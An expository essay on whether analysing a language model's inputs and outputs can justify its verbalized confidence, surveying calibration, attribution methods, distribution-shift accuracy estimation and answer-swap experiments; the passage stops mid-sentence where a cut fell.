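# Can input-output analysis of a model justify its expressed confidence?

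## The question and its terms

A language model that answers a question can also state how sure it is of the answer. For example, a model asked who directed *Fight Club* might reply "David Fincher, 90 per cent confident". The 90 per cent is the model's expressed confidence, which many papers call verbal or verbalized confidence. Models can also express confidence in words. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave models ten phrases to choose from, ranging from "No chance", for a probability between 0 and 0.1, to "Almost certain", for 0.9 to 1.0.

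Such figures appeal to users who cannot check every answer and would like to know which ones to check. Expressed confidence also takes almost no effort to collect. But Podolak and Verma (2025) write in *Read Your Own Mind* that researchers have no consensus on what it represents or where it comes from.

The 90 raises three separate questions. What made the model produce that number instead of 60? Are answers given with a 90 right nine times in ten? Is the user entitled to rely on the 90 for this answer about this film?

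Explaining why a model states a certain confidence doesn't show that the confidence is calibrated, and neither explanation nor calibration shows that it is justified for a particular answer. Suppose a developer had trained the model to append "90 per cent confident" to every reply. That training would almost completely explain why the model produced the number. Whether nine in ten of its answers were right would depend on how hard the questions were, and on an easy quiz they might well be. A user who knew all of this could still wonder whether to trust the 90 per cent on a question about *Fight Club*, since the model would have attached the same figure to a wrong answer.

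### From text to probabilities

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe a language model as a mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and outputs, for every token in its vocabulary, an estimated probability that it comes next. To generate text, the software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the function again. For example, "Who directed Fight Club?" may yield "David", and the question with "David" added may then yield "Fincher".

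If the reply includes a confidence figure such as "90", the model samples that figure just as it samples the rest of the text, so another run of the same question might produce 80 or 95. Keeling and Street therefore warn against treating a single reported figure as a direct reading of the model's degree of belief. Whether models have degrees of belief at all is a further question.

### Three numbers for one answer

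Besides expressed confidence, a researcher can attach a token probability to the answer "David Fincher". This is the probability that the model assigns to the pieces of text that make up its answer. If "David" has probability 0.80 after the question, and "Fincher" has probability 0.95 after the question plus "David", the whole answer has probability 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. Such products shrink as answers get longer, so some researchers instead take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which here is about 0.87. A variant in Keeling and Street puts the claim to the model as a true-or-false question and uses the probability of the token "True".

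The remaining number, sampling agreement, is the share of repeated answers to one question that have the same meaning. In Keeling and Street's illustration, a model that names Fincher in 95 of 100 trials has a sampling agreement of about 95 per cent. A model that names Fincher 40 times, Quentin Tarantino 25 times and Sofia Coppola 35 times has about 40 per cent, but it could still write "90 per cent confident" after any one of those answers.

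The numbers can differ even in a well-behaved model because they measure different things. Some of the probability outside the 0.76 may belong to "It was David Fincher" or "Fincher". These also name David Fincher, so sampling agreement would count them too and be higher, perhaps 85 in 100. Podolak and Verma draw a similar contrast in a diagram about where Charles Babbage was born. The model answers "Cambridge" with a stated confidence of 80 per cent, but when the question is repeated, it answers Cambridge five times and London twice, an agreement of about 71 per cent.

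The experimenter's settings matter too. Before each draw, a parameter called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution. If the network gives token *k* a raw score x_k, its probability at temperature T is

p_k = e^(x_k/T) / Σ_i e^(x_i/T).

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 to two candidate one-token answers at temperature T = 1, the leading candidate's probability rises to 0.84 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.60 at T = 2. Agreement between samples therefore changes with temperature even though the model stays the same. Keeling and Street suggest that the least arbitrary choice is to sample from the full distribution at the temperature used in training, typically 1.

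Token probability has a similar problem, because an answer's token probability depends on the text that precedes it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested this with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They held fixed each answer, its expressed confidence and its grade as right or wrong, and varied only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability (as a geometric mean). The average was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the original prompt, which asked for a best guess and a probability.

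Measures of a model's confidence can differ widely. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of five models, average expressed confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than token probability on the same items. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared expressed confidence with sampling agreement and with signals from inside the network. They found a pooled correlation of 0.086, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. When they asked for confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, 13,121 of 15,000 replies gave 90 or more. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and the size of the gap may well differ in larger models.

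### With and without an answer key

"Input-output analysis" covers two activities that have less in common than the shared name suggests.

Dependence analysis studies how outputs change with inputs, without using the correct answers. A researcher might reword the *Fight Club* question, or insert "I think it was Tarantino", or drop the request for a short reply, and record each time whether the 90 moves. Kim and Kang's shift from 0.149 to 0.732 is a result of this kind, since nobody needs to know who directed anything in order to observe it. Attribution methods pursue the same aim by crediting parts of the input with shares of the output, so much of the 90 to the film's title and so much to the instruction. (Keeling and Street's title uses the word differently, for the ascribing of confidence to a model.)

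A calibration test does need the correct answers. The researcher collects many replies, groups them by expressed confidence and counts how many in each group are right. A model is calibrated if, for every value *c* that it states,

P(correct | stated confidence = c) = c.

If a model gives 200 answers with 90 per cent confidence, about 180 should be correct. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, the models' average expressed confidence exceeded their accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points. Rewording the questions would not have revealed this gap without the answer key.

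Whether input-output analysis can justify a model's expressed confidence depends on which of these activities one means. A calibration test involves checking many answers against facts such as who directed the film, while dependence analysis doesn't use such facts at all.

The probability in the equation is a success rate over a set of questions that somebody has to choose. This set, used to judge a single case, is called the reference class. The *Fight Club* question could belong to several: questions about films, questions about famous films, or perhaps questions that come fortieth in a long conversation. A model could be right 95 per cent of the time in one of these groups and 70 per cent in another. Ghosh and colleagues divided questions in one such way, separating trivia about the most popular subjects from trivia about the least popular.

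Calibration also doesn't show whether confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. A model that gets 70 per cent of a quiz right and writes "70 per cent" every time is calibrated on that quiz, but its confidence is no help in deciding which answers to check. The ability to separate them is called discrimination. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Kim and Kang's models, expressed confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. Token probability scored 0.568 when they read it after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt, so which signal discriminated better depended on the context.

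Faithful confidence, a further property, is stated confidence that matches the model's own internal or sampled uncertainty, whether or not that uncertainty is accurate. A model that names Tarantino in 90 of 100 trials and says it is 90 per cent confident is faithful, even though it is wrong about the film. Confidence can also be calibrated without being faithful. Keeling and Street quote a 2022 remark by Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person.

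### Looking inside the model

Expressed confidence and sampling agreement require only the model's replies. Token probability requires access to the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in those replies. Other methods require the network's hidden states, or activations, which are the numbers it computes between input and output. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) sorts confidence signals along these lines.

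A probe is a simple predictor trained on labelled examples of a model's activations to read off some property, such as whether the answer is correct. A probe for correctness needs an answer key to supply the labels. Ghosh and colleagues did not need one because they trained their probes to predict whether a model's repeated answers would disagree. In steering, the researcher instead alters the activations by adding a chosen direction, then observes how the output changes, for instance whether the 90 drops to 60 while the answer stays "David Fincher".

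### Explaining a figure and justifying it

An engineer might have the complete circuit diagram of a digital thermometer and know how warmth changes the sensor, how the chip uses stored coefficients to convert the sensor's signal into degrees, and how the result reaches the display. If a technician enters one coefficient wrongly, the thermometer might show 24 °C in a room at 21 °C. The engineer can explain how every component contributed to that reading, but the reading is still wrong. NIST, the American standards institute, lists wrongly entered calibration coefficients among the typical causes of erroneous readings, along with shocks and drift. For a digital thermometer used over a narrow range, it recommends checking that the thermometer reads 0 °C in melting ice.

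If the engineer also knew what the coefficient should have been, she would spot the fault from the diagram. But she would then know how sensor signals relate to real temperatures, as well as how this display came to show 24. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* makes the same distinction between an instrument's indication, such as the digits on a display, and a measurement outcome, which is a claim about the object measured. The "90" in the model's reply is at first an indication, and getting from an indication to an outcome takes assumptions about the instrument, its surroundings and its calibration.

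Philosophers draw a similar distinction between reasons that explain and reasons that justify. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, Galahad sticks pins in a Paraguayan flag because he hates Paraguayans and believes that the pins will destroy them. His reasons explain his action but do nothing to justify it. Lancelot campaigns for the rainforest only to impress Guinevere, yet the campaign may be well worth supporting for reasons unrelated to his motives. *Reasons for Action* is about actions, but it suggests that much of the point extends to attitudes for which one can sensibly ask for reasons. Lancelot's case is relevant to language models because a model's stated confidence could also have an unimpressive origin and still be well supported on other grounds.

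Warrant here means adequate support for holding a given degree of confidence. Accounts of justification differ on what makes support adequate, and in particular on whether a good track record is enough. An answer can be wrong even when 90 per cent confidence in it is warranted, since one in ten such answers should be wrong if the figure is right.

A defeater is evidence that removes the support for a claim without necessarily showing that the claim is false. Someone who learns that the technician mistyped a coefficient can no longer infer from the display that the room is at 24 °C, although it might be. Similarly, the user with the *Fight Club* question might discover that the company running the model had instructed it to sound sure of itself. Fincher did direct the film, and 90 may be a sensible figure, but the user would need some other reason to trust that figure.

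## The argument that input-output dependence cannot establish warrant

Imagine an analyst patient enough to put every possible question to a model, in every possible wording, and to record each answer with its confidence figure. She would know the model's whole mapping from inputs to outputs, and she could compute any attribution score or perturbation result from her records. There is a short argument that even she could not tell, from those records alone, whether a 90 is warranted:

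1. Dependence analysis yields only facts about the model's mapping from inputs to outputs.
2. Whether 90 per cent confidence is warranted depends partly on whether the answers are true.
3. The same mapping is compatible with different patterns of true and false answers.

So facts about how a model's outputs depend on its inputs do not entail that its confidence is warranted. The inference holds only if the patterns differ enough to affect warrant, but it's easy to find patterns that differ a great deal.

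### Ten answers and two answer keys

Suppose a model answers ten true-or-false questions about films and states 90 per cent confidence in each answer. Under one answer key, nine of the ten are right. If every entry in the key were reversed, only one of those same answers would be right, and the stated confidence would be far too high.

The model's behaviour is the same in both cases. If inserting "I think it was Tarantino" lowers one of the figures from 90 to 70, it does so under both keys. If an attribution method attributes most of another figure to the film's title, that result is also the same under both. Knowing the model's weights would not help either, since they are the same.

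A test-taker's answers alone may not narrow down its score. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, counted the possible evaluations for a ten-item test with two labels, *a* and *b*. An evaluation consists of three numbers: how many items are truly *a*, how many of those the test-taker got right, and how many of the *b* items it got right. There are 286 possible evaluations before anyone sees the responses. If the test-taker answered *a* four times and *b* six times, 35 remain, and they include every total score from zero to ten.

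The example generalises to any number of questions and any confidence function. Let c(x) be the confidence the model states on question x. We can make the function perfectly calibrated, apart from rounding in small groups, by marking as correct a share c of the answers given with each confidence c, for example 90 in every 100 at 90 per cent. We can make the same function badly miscalibrated by marking every answer wrong if its confidence is 50 per cent or more, and right if it is lower. The gap between confidence and accuracy at each value c is then the larger of c and 1 − c, so it is never below 50 percentage points.

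This construction assumes that the answers are logically independent. If a model has named both Fincher and Tarantino as the sole director of *Fight Club*, with 90 per cent confidence each time, the two answers cannot both be labelled correct. Consistency tests use the fact that such contradictions rule out some labellings.

### When the input contains the evidence

The claim that dependence analysis yields only facts about the mapping looks doubtful for summaries and for questions about a document. Suppose a user pastes in a press release for *Fight Club* and asks who it names as director. The analyst deletes the sentence that names Fincher, and the model's confidence drops from 90 to 30. This shows her that the confidence depends on that sentence. Having read the sentence, she also knows that the answer is correct, because here a correct answer only has to match the release.

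But she could mark the answer only because she had read the release. An analyst who ran the same deletion on a release in a language she couldn't read would see the same drop from 90 to 30 but couldn't mark the answer. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, similarly argues that one can judge whether a model's explanation is coherent without looking at the world, but must compare it with facts to judge whether it is grounded.

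I think the premise holds under the narrow definition of dependence analysis, but this case limits its practical importance. When the prompt contains the answer key, an analyst can easily supply what the perturbation results lack. The deletion test may even save her work by showing which sentence of a 200-page document to read.

### When warrant does not require truth

Evidentialists would object that a degree of confidence is warranted when it fits the available evidence, whether or not the belief is true. Someone who has read the same director's name in three respected film guides may be warranted in being 90 per cent confident of it, even if all three guides copied one misprint. On this view, the reversed answer key doesn't by itself show that the model's 90s were unwarranted.

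This is a reasonable objection to the premise as worded, but it does little to support dependence analysis. An evidentialist still has to ask what the evidence was and how strongly it supported each answer. When a model answers without being given a document, any evidence it has presumably comes from its training texts, and careful film guides or careless gossip could in principle have produced the same input-output mapping.

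An answer key is also evidence once someone has seen it. If each of the ten answers had an independent 90 per cent chance of being right, the probability of getting at most one right would be about 1 in 110 million. An evidentialist who saw the reversed key could hardly keep defending the 90 per cent confidence levels.

### When the truth could not have been different

Mathematical questions have only one possible set of correct answers. The sum of 7,823 and 4,567 is 12,390 and could not have been anything else, so a model's mapping on arithmetic questions is logically compatible with only one pattern of truth. In this logical sense, any fact entails that the sum is 12,390, because no fact could hold without the sum being 12,390.

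That does not help an analyst who can't add. For all she knows, either key might be the right one, and she cannot find out which by rewording the question to see whether the model's confidence changes. The premise should therefore be that she cannot tell from her dependence results which pattern of truth is the actual one. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes that a system knows a domain such as arithmetic if a single finite mechanism can produce correct outputs over an unbounded range of inputs. Applying that proposal to a particular model still requires a standard of correctness, such as the rules of addition.

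Questions about the model's own behaviour are another exception, because the model's outputs determine the correct answers. If a model predicts with 90 per cent confidence that it would name Fincher when asked about *Fight Club*, a full record of its inputs and outputs would show whether the prediction is right.

### From "does not entail" to "gives no support"

With those amendments the argument seems sound to me, but its conclusion is fairly weak. Hardly any evidence entails what it supports. For example, people sensibly rely on a thermometer even though its display doesn't entail the temperature of the room. So it would be a mistake to conclude that dependence results give no support to claims about warrant.

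Suppose a laboratory has tested 100 earlier models against answer keys and found 50 of them well calibrated. Adding an irrelevant hint to their prompts shifted the confidence of 10 of the well-calibrated models and 40 of the others. The laboratory now adds the hint to a similar new model's prompts, and its confidence shifts too. Of the 50 earlier models that reacted this way, 10 were well calibrated, so the probability that the new model is well calibrated falls from 50 per cent to 20 per cent. The perturbation result is informative because the laboratory had already graded the 100 earlier models.

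*Operadic consistency* (2026) contains a real example of this kind of inference. The researchers computed a consistency score for each of twelve language models from the model's own outputs on multi-step reasoning questions. They fitted a straight line from score to accuracy on eleven of the models and used it to predict the accuracy of the twelfth. The predictions were off by about 3 percentage points on average. This is impressive, but the researchers fitted each line to models they had graded on the same dataset, and anyone who can grade eleven models on a set of questions can also grade the twelfth. The method would be useful in practice for questions that nobody has graded, but there one has to assume that the line still holds.

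### What has to stay the same

Machine-learning researchers have worked out in some detail which assumptions of this sort are enough. In the standard problem, a developer has labelled examples from one setting (the source) and unlabelled inputs from another (the target), and she wants to know how accurate her classifier is on the target.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that a developer can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if her assumptions, together with the source data and the target inputs, fix the probability of each label given each target input. The proof generalizes the example of the two answer keys. If two different labellings of the target remain possible, the accuracy of a classifier that matches one of them wherever they differ depends on which labelling is real, although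 everything the developer can observe is the same. (Some other classifier might be equally accurate under both.) So no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of change between source and target.

Either of two common assumptions does suffice. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each label given an input stays the same, and every kind of input in the target also appears in the source. Under label shift, the mix of labels changes, but the distribution of inputs with a given label stays the same. In either case, the developer can reweight her labelled examples to match the target and calculate the model's accuracy on it.

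The data may not show which assumption is right. Suppose a crude model calls every short claim about films true and every long one false. The labelled source has 100 true claims, 90 of them short, and 100 false claims, 40 of them short. The model gets 150 of the 200 right, or 75 per cent. In a new unlabelled batch, 80 per cent of the claims are short.

- Under label shift, 90 per cent of true claims and 40 per cent of false claims are still short. The new batch must then be 80 per cent true, and the model's accuracy on it is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84 per cent.
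- Under covariate shift, a short claim is still true 90 times in 130 and a long one still false 60 times in 70. The accuracy is then 0.8 × 69 + 0.2 × 86, or about 73 per cent.

Both estimates use the same labelled claims and the same new batch. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two bell curves, and show that a method that is right under one assumption must be wrong under the other.

Calibration raises the same issue. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) presents an estimator of calibration error for an unlabeled target. The estimator assumes label shift.

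When applied to a language model's expressed confidence, the covariate-shift assumption can come close to assuming the answer. Suppose the only recorded feature of each new question is the confidence the model states in its answer. Covariate shift then means that answers given with 90 per cent confidence are right as often on the new questions as on the old ones, which is what the user wanted to find out. The assumption may be reasonable if the new questions come from the same stream of users as the old, but it would be much less so if the old questions were about famous films and the new ones are about tax law.

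Later work has relaxed the assumptions but still needs some. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) gives guarantees when the labels and a few features shift together. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) allows the inputs within each class to change as well, but only in a restricted way. Among other things, it requires that no class's input distribution be a weighted combination of the others'. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), researchers have so far studied the problem mainly under strong assumptions about where the change originates.

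### How well the estimates work

Estimates made without target labels can nevertheless be very good. Garg and colleagues proposed a simple method that they call Average Thresholded Confidence. If a classifier gets 80 per cent of the labelled source examples right, the method finds the confidence level that 80 per cent of those examples exceed. If 65 per cent of the target examples exceed the same level, the estimated accuracy on the target is 65 per cent. (Confidence here is computed from the classifier's output probabilities and has nothing to do with figures written in text.)

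On natural variations of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the better version of the method missed the true accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points on average. On four datasets containing kinds of animal or object absent from training, its average errors ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points. The experiments used image classifiers and a small text classifier, so these figures may not carry over to current language models. Still, it's discouraging that the estimates were worst on unfamiliar material, where a user would most like to know whether a stated confidence of 90 means anything.

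A different approach uses agreement between models. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when many neural networks' accuracies on the target are plotted against their accuracies on the source, the points often fall near a line (on a suitably transformed scale). When they do, the rates at which pairs of networks agree on the target, plotted against the rates at which they agree on the source, fall near almost the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer can fit the line from agreement rates and use it to convert a known source accuracy into an estimate of target accuracy. The paper explicitly does not claim that this pattern is universal.

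For language models, how well agreement between copies of a model predicts their accuracy depends on how the copies came to differ. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested this on GPT-2 and OPT, two early models. The researchers trained copies of each model further to answer questions about passages of text, then tested them on text from Reddit. The accuracy estimates had an average relative error of 3.5 per cent when the copies had started training with different random values in their last layer, 9.6 per cent when they had only seen the training data in different orders, and 13.9 per cent when they had seen different subsets of it. Copies that are too similar make the same mistakes on the new text, so their agreement stays high while their accuracy falls.

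Agreement can also fail to track accuracy when the models come from different families. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' errors in maths tutoring dialogues. They agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with the human reference labels. Their majority vote agreed with those labels at 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, no better than the best single model. By contrast, in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), four models read eye charts, and each model's agreement with the majority reading closely tracked its true accuracy. The correlation was 0.998 across eight combinations of model and mode, slightly inflated because each model also had a vote in the majority. Someone who had only the models' outputs could not have told which of these two cases they were in.

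The explanation is probably shared errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models acting as judges, and found stronger dependence among the most accurate models. Methods that infer accuracy from agreement alone often assume that errors are independent, so *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (2022) advises pairing classifiers that work on different principles, to avoid shared causes of error. Language models trained on much the same text are poorly suited to such pairing.

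Disagreement between graders is more useful than agreement because it can show that they are not all accurate. Corrada-Emmanuel compared two graders, GPT-4 and a panel of humans, which had each judged 25 pairs of chatbot replies as a win for the first, a win for the second or a tie. Using only the tallies, he showed that no answer key could put both graders above 46 per cent accuracy on all three verdicts. He points out that this method can never detect an error on which the graders agree.

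### What no quantity of outputs can supply

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that no number of prompts or models can make up for missing labels if their errors may depend on one another in any way. Suppose a model reviews 1,000 answers and approves 900 of them, and let θ be the share that are really right. The model may approve right and wrong answers at the same 90% rate, in which case one would expect 900 approvals whatever θ is. So θ could be anything from 0 to 1. The same range remains possible with any number of repeated prompts and any panel of models. Assuming that right answers are approved at least as often as wrong ones doesn't help, because the two rates could still be equal.

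Known error rates do help. If the reviewer approves at least a share a of right answers and rejects at least a share b of wrong ones, and w is the share that it approves overall, then

(w + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ w/a,

with both limits cut off at 0 and 1. With w = 0.9, a = 0.95 and b = 0.8, θ must lie between 87.5 and 94.7 per cent. That is a useful range, but the values of a and b have to come from outside, normally from a test on answers that somebody has checked.

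*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) reaches a related conclusion in a more abstract setting. It considers a collection of possible worlds, each of which fixes which statements are true. A detector sees one true statement after another from the actual world, can query the model without limit, and must eventually settle on whether the model ever produces falsehoods. For most collections of worlds, no detector can succeed, because the true statements seen so far may fit both a world in which the model's other claims are true and a smaller one in which some of them are false. If the detector also receives false statements labelled as false, it can succeed for every countable collection. The theorem holds in the limit, with no bound on how long the detector takes, so it gives no estimate of how many labels a developer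 would need.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many labels are needed for classifiers that return a list of plausible labels instead of a single one. The classifier includes a label if its score passes a threshold, and the developer wants thresholds that keep the true label on the list in, say, 90 per cent of cases for every class. The paper shows that two target distributions can look identical without labels and yet need different thresholds. A rule that must meet the developer's goal on both will return needlessly long lists on one of them, and more unlabelled inputs do not change this. With labelled target examples, the developer can find the right thresholds. To get each threshold to within ε when there are K classes, she needs a number of labels per class that grows in proportion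 to (log K)/ε², so halving the tolerated error takes about four times as many labels.

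## What experiments on inputs reveal about where confidence comes from

When a model replies "David Fincher, 90 per cent confident", most readers will assume the 90 per cent refers to that answer. If it does, the figure should usually change when the answer changes. A researcher can test this by replacing "David Fincher" with "Quentin Tarantino" and having the model generate only the confidence figure. The answer counts as an input here because it comes before the figure.

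Changing one part of the input like this is the simpler of the two basic designs in dependence analysis. The other, attribution, leaves the input unchanged and assigns each part a share of the stated confidence.

### Integrated gradients step by step

Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, used both designs to find out how much a model's confidence depends on its answer. One of their attribution methods, integrated gradients, compares the actual input with a baseline, which is an input meant to contain no information. The calculation has five steps:

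1. Choose a number F to explain, for example the probability that the model assigns to "9" when it states its confidence on a scale from 0 to 9.
2. Choose the baseline x′. The network represents each token as a list of numbers, and Seo and colleagues set all of these to zero.
3. Move from the baseline to the actual input x in small equal steps, changing all the numbers together. Seo and colleagues used 1,024 steps.
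4. At each step, compute the gradient for each input number, which is the rate at which F would change if that number alone changed slightly.
5. Average each number's gradients over all the steps, and multiply the average by the distance that the number has moved.

In symbols, the score of input number i is

(x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. Adding up the scores of a token's numbers gives a score for the token. The scores of all the tokens together add up to F(x) − F(x′), so they explain why the output differs from its value at the baseline.

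The choice of baseline can greatly change how much of the model's confidence is attributed to the answer. Suppose that q is 1 when the question is present and 0 when it is absent, that a does the same for the answer, and that the model's confidence is 0.5 + 0.2q + 0.2qa. The confidence is 0.9 with both present and 0.5 with neither. If the baseline has neither, q and a rise together from 0 to 1 along the path. The gradient for the answer is 0.2q, which averages 0.1, and the gradient for the question averages 0.3, so the answer gets a quarter of the total difference of 0.4. If the baseline instead includes the question but not the answer, its confidence is 0.7, and the answer gets all of the remaining 0.2.

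Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. A finding that the answer contributed little to a model's confidence can't be interpreted without knowing what the comparison was. An input of zeros is an awkward comparison for text because it doesn't normally correspond to any words a user could type.

### The limits of attribution

A more general problem is that attribution methods with two common properties can do no better than random guessing when used to infer how a model behaves, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. The properties are completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the difference from the baseline, and linearity, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP, another popular method, have both.

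For example, suppose a model has a single input number, and its confidence is 0.5 at the baseline and 0.9 at the actual input. By completeness, the input's score is 0.4, whether the confidence rose steadily between those points or rose to 0.95 and then started to fall. A slight further increase in the input would raise the confidence in the first case and lower it in the second.

The theorem shows that these methods can fail on moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, but not that they fail on any particular language model. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude from it that once a researcher has decided exactly what she wants to know, running the model repeatedly can work better than a complicated attribution method. For example, she can test whether the model would still report 90 for a different answer by changing the answer and running the model again.

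### Swapping the answer

Seo and colleagues tested two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset, they sampled up to 30 answers per question from the model. For two multiple-choice datasets, they used the listed options. After each answer, they recorded the model's probability distribution over the possible confidence ratings.

They then compared the distributions for each pair of answers by their Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, this is

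JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P_k ln(P_k/M_k) + ½ Σ Q_k ln(Q_k/M_k),

where k runs over the possible ratings. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and ln 2, about 0.693, when they do not overlap at all. Seo and colleagues found that the values clustered near zero, with a long tail of larger ones, and concluded that stated confidence is nearly independent of the answer.

They count two distributions as similar if the divergence is 0.1 or less, which is rather lenient. If a model gives a rating of 9 with probability 0.8 and a rating of 5 with probability 0.2 after one answer, and the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6 after another, the chance of a top rating has halved, but the divergence is only 0.086. The clustering near zero is therefore better evidence for their conclusion than the share of pairs below the threshold.

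Their other tests also suggest that the models' stated confidence depends little on the answer. When the researchers replaced the answer with meaningless padding, the untrained models still stated high confidence. They also used attention rollout, which estimates each token's influence by combining the weights that each layer of the network gives to earlier tokens. By this measure, the answer influenced the confidence less than the question did. In an example with integrated gradients, the ten highest-scoring tokens included formatting markers and words from the instructions, such as "Provide" and "only", but not the answer, "Exile".

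### Training a model to use its answer

If a model's confidence ratings are poor because they ignore the answer, training the model to base them on the answer should improve them. Seo and colleagues trained three models, each on one to two thousand examples that paired a right and a wrong answer to the same TriviaQA question. The training objective pushed apart the distributions of confidence ratings for the right and wrong answers, rewarded higher average confidence in the right answer, and encouraged the two averages to add up to 1. It also included a term that preserved the model's ability to answer questions.

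The table gives the results for two of the models. Expected calibration error is roughly the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, here in percentage points.

| Model and dataset | Calibration error before | After | AUROC before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 21.9 | 6.2 | 0.527 | 0.774 |
| Gemma, MMLU | 21.0 | 5.6 | 0.501 | 0.659 |
| Gemma, LogiQA | 39.1 | 11.9 | 0.509 | 0.578 |
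| Llama, TriviaQA | 16.9 | 10.4 | 0.562 | 0.770 |
| Llama, MMLU | 26.9 | 8.6 | 0.508 | 0.692 |
| Llama, LogiQA | 53.8 | 23.0 | 0.505 | 0.579 |

The improvement on the other two datasets is encouraging because the models trained only on TriviaQA. Their accuracy changed by at most about three points. Instructing the untrained models to consider their answers had much less effect. Gemma's error on TriviaQA fell only from 21.9 to 21.4.

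One partial version, which is more revealing than the full method, kept the term that pushed the two distributions apart but dropped the terms that specified which answer should get more confidence. Gemma's calibration error on TriviaQA still fell to 8.6. Its average squared error was also lower than if it had stated its overall accuracy every time, so its confidence must have separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent. This suggests that the model already had some information about which answers were right but had not been using it when it stated its confidence.

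But the researchers needed an answer key to assemble the pairs. Their swap test found a fault without one, but they used one to repair the fault and to check the repair. Making confidence depend on the answer also isn't the only way to improve calibration. A competing method, ConfTuner, trains confidence directly against correctness. It did slightly better on TriviaQA for both models in the table, though usually worse on the other datasets.

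### Plausible wrong answers

A second swap experiment narrows the claim that confidence does not depend on the answer. Kim and Kang supplied answers to their five models, and the models generated only the probability. Some of the answers were correct, and others were wrong answers that another model had given to the same question, which made them at least plausible. Where no such wrong answer existed, Kim and Kang supplied the correct answer to an unrelated question.

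On average, the models stated 82 per cent confidence in the correct answers, 76 per cent in the plausible wrong ones and 18 per cent in the answers to unrelated questions. So their confidence did depend on the answer when the answer was absurd. Seo and colleagues took their alternatives from the model's own samples or from multiple-choice options, few of which would have been absurd.

The three averages come from different sets of questions. When Kim and Kang compared a correct and a plausible wrong answer to the same question, the correct answer received only 5.6 percentage points more confidence. In 46 per cent of pairs both answers received the same confidence, and in 22 per cent the wrong answer received more.

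The wording of the answer affected confidence more than its correctness did. TriviaQA lists several acceptable forms of each answer, and supplying the standard form instead of the first listed alternative raised confidence by 11.4 points. When Kim and Kang used the alternative form for the correct answer, confidence was 1.9 points higher for the plausible wrong answer. The standard form matched the models' own correct answers in 77 per cent of cases and the alternative in 18 per cent, so familiar wording may account for much of the effect.

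These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the models. A plausible wrong answer is available only if another model got the question wrong, so the questions tend to be hard, and the models' accuracy on them was only 24 per cent. A model that can't identify a film's director can hardly be expected to rate the right name above another likely one. It could still assign low confidence to both, but these models typically assigned high confidence to both. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) calls this tendency suggestibility, and it also raises a question of logical coherence.

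Supplying an answer might also affect the model in some way unrelated to the answer's content. To check this, Kim and Kang gave the models their own answers. Average confidence changed by at most 2.2 points for any combination of model and dataset.

### Rewording the question

A model's confidence should often change when the meaning of its answer changes, but not when only the wording of the request does. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested both across 11 models and ten ways of estimating confidence. They asked each question with ten differently worded instructions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and compared the confidence estimates when the answers had the same meaning. Separately, they drew ten answers to each question from a single prompt, used GPT-4o to group them by meaning, and compared the estimates within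 and between groups.

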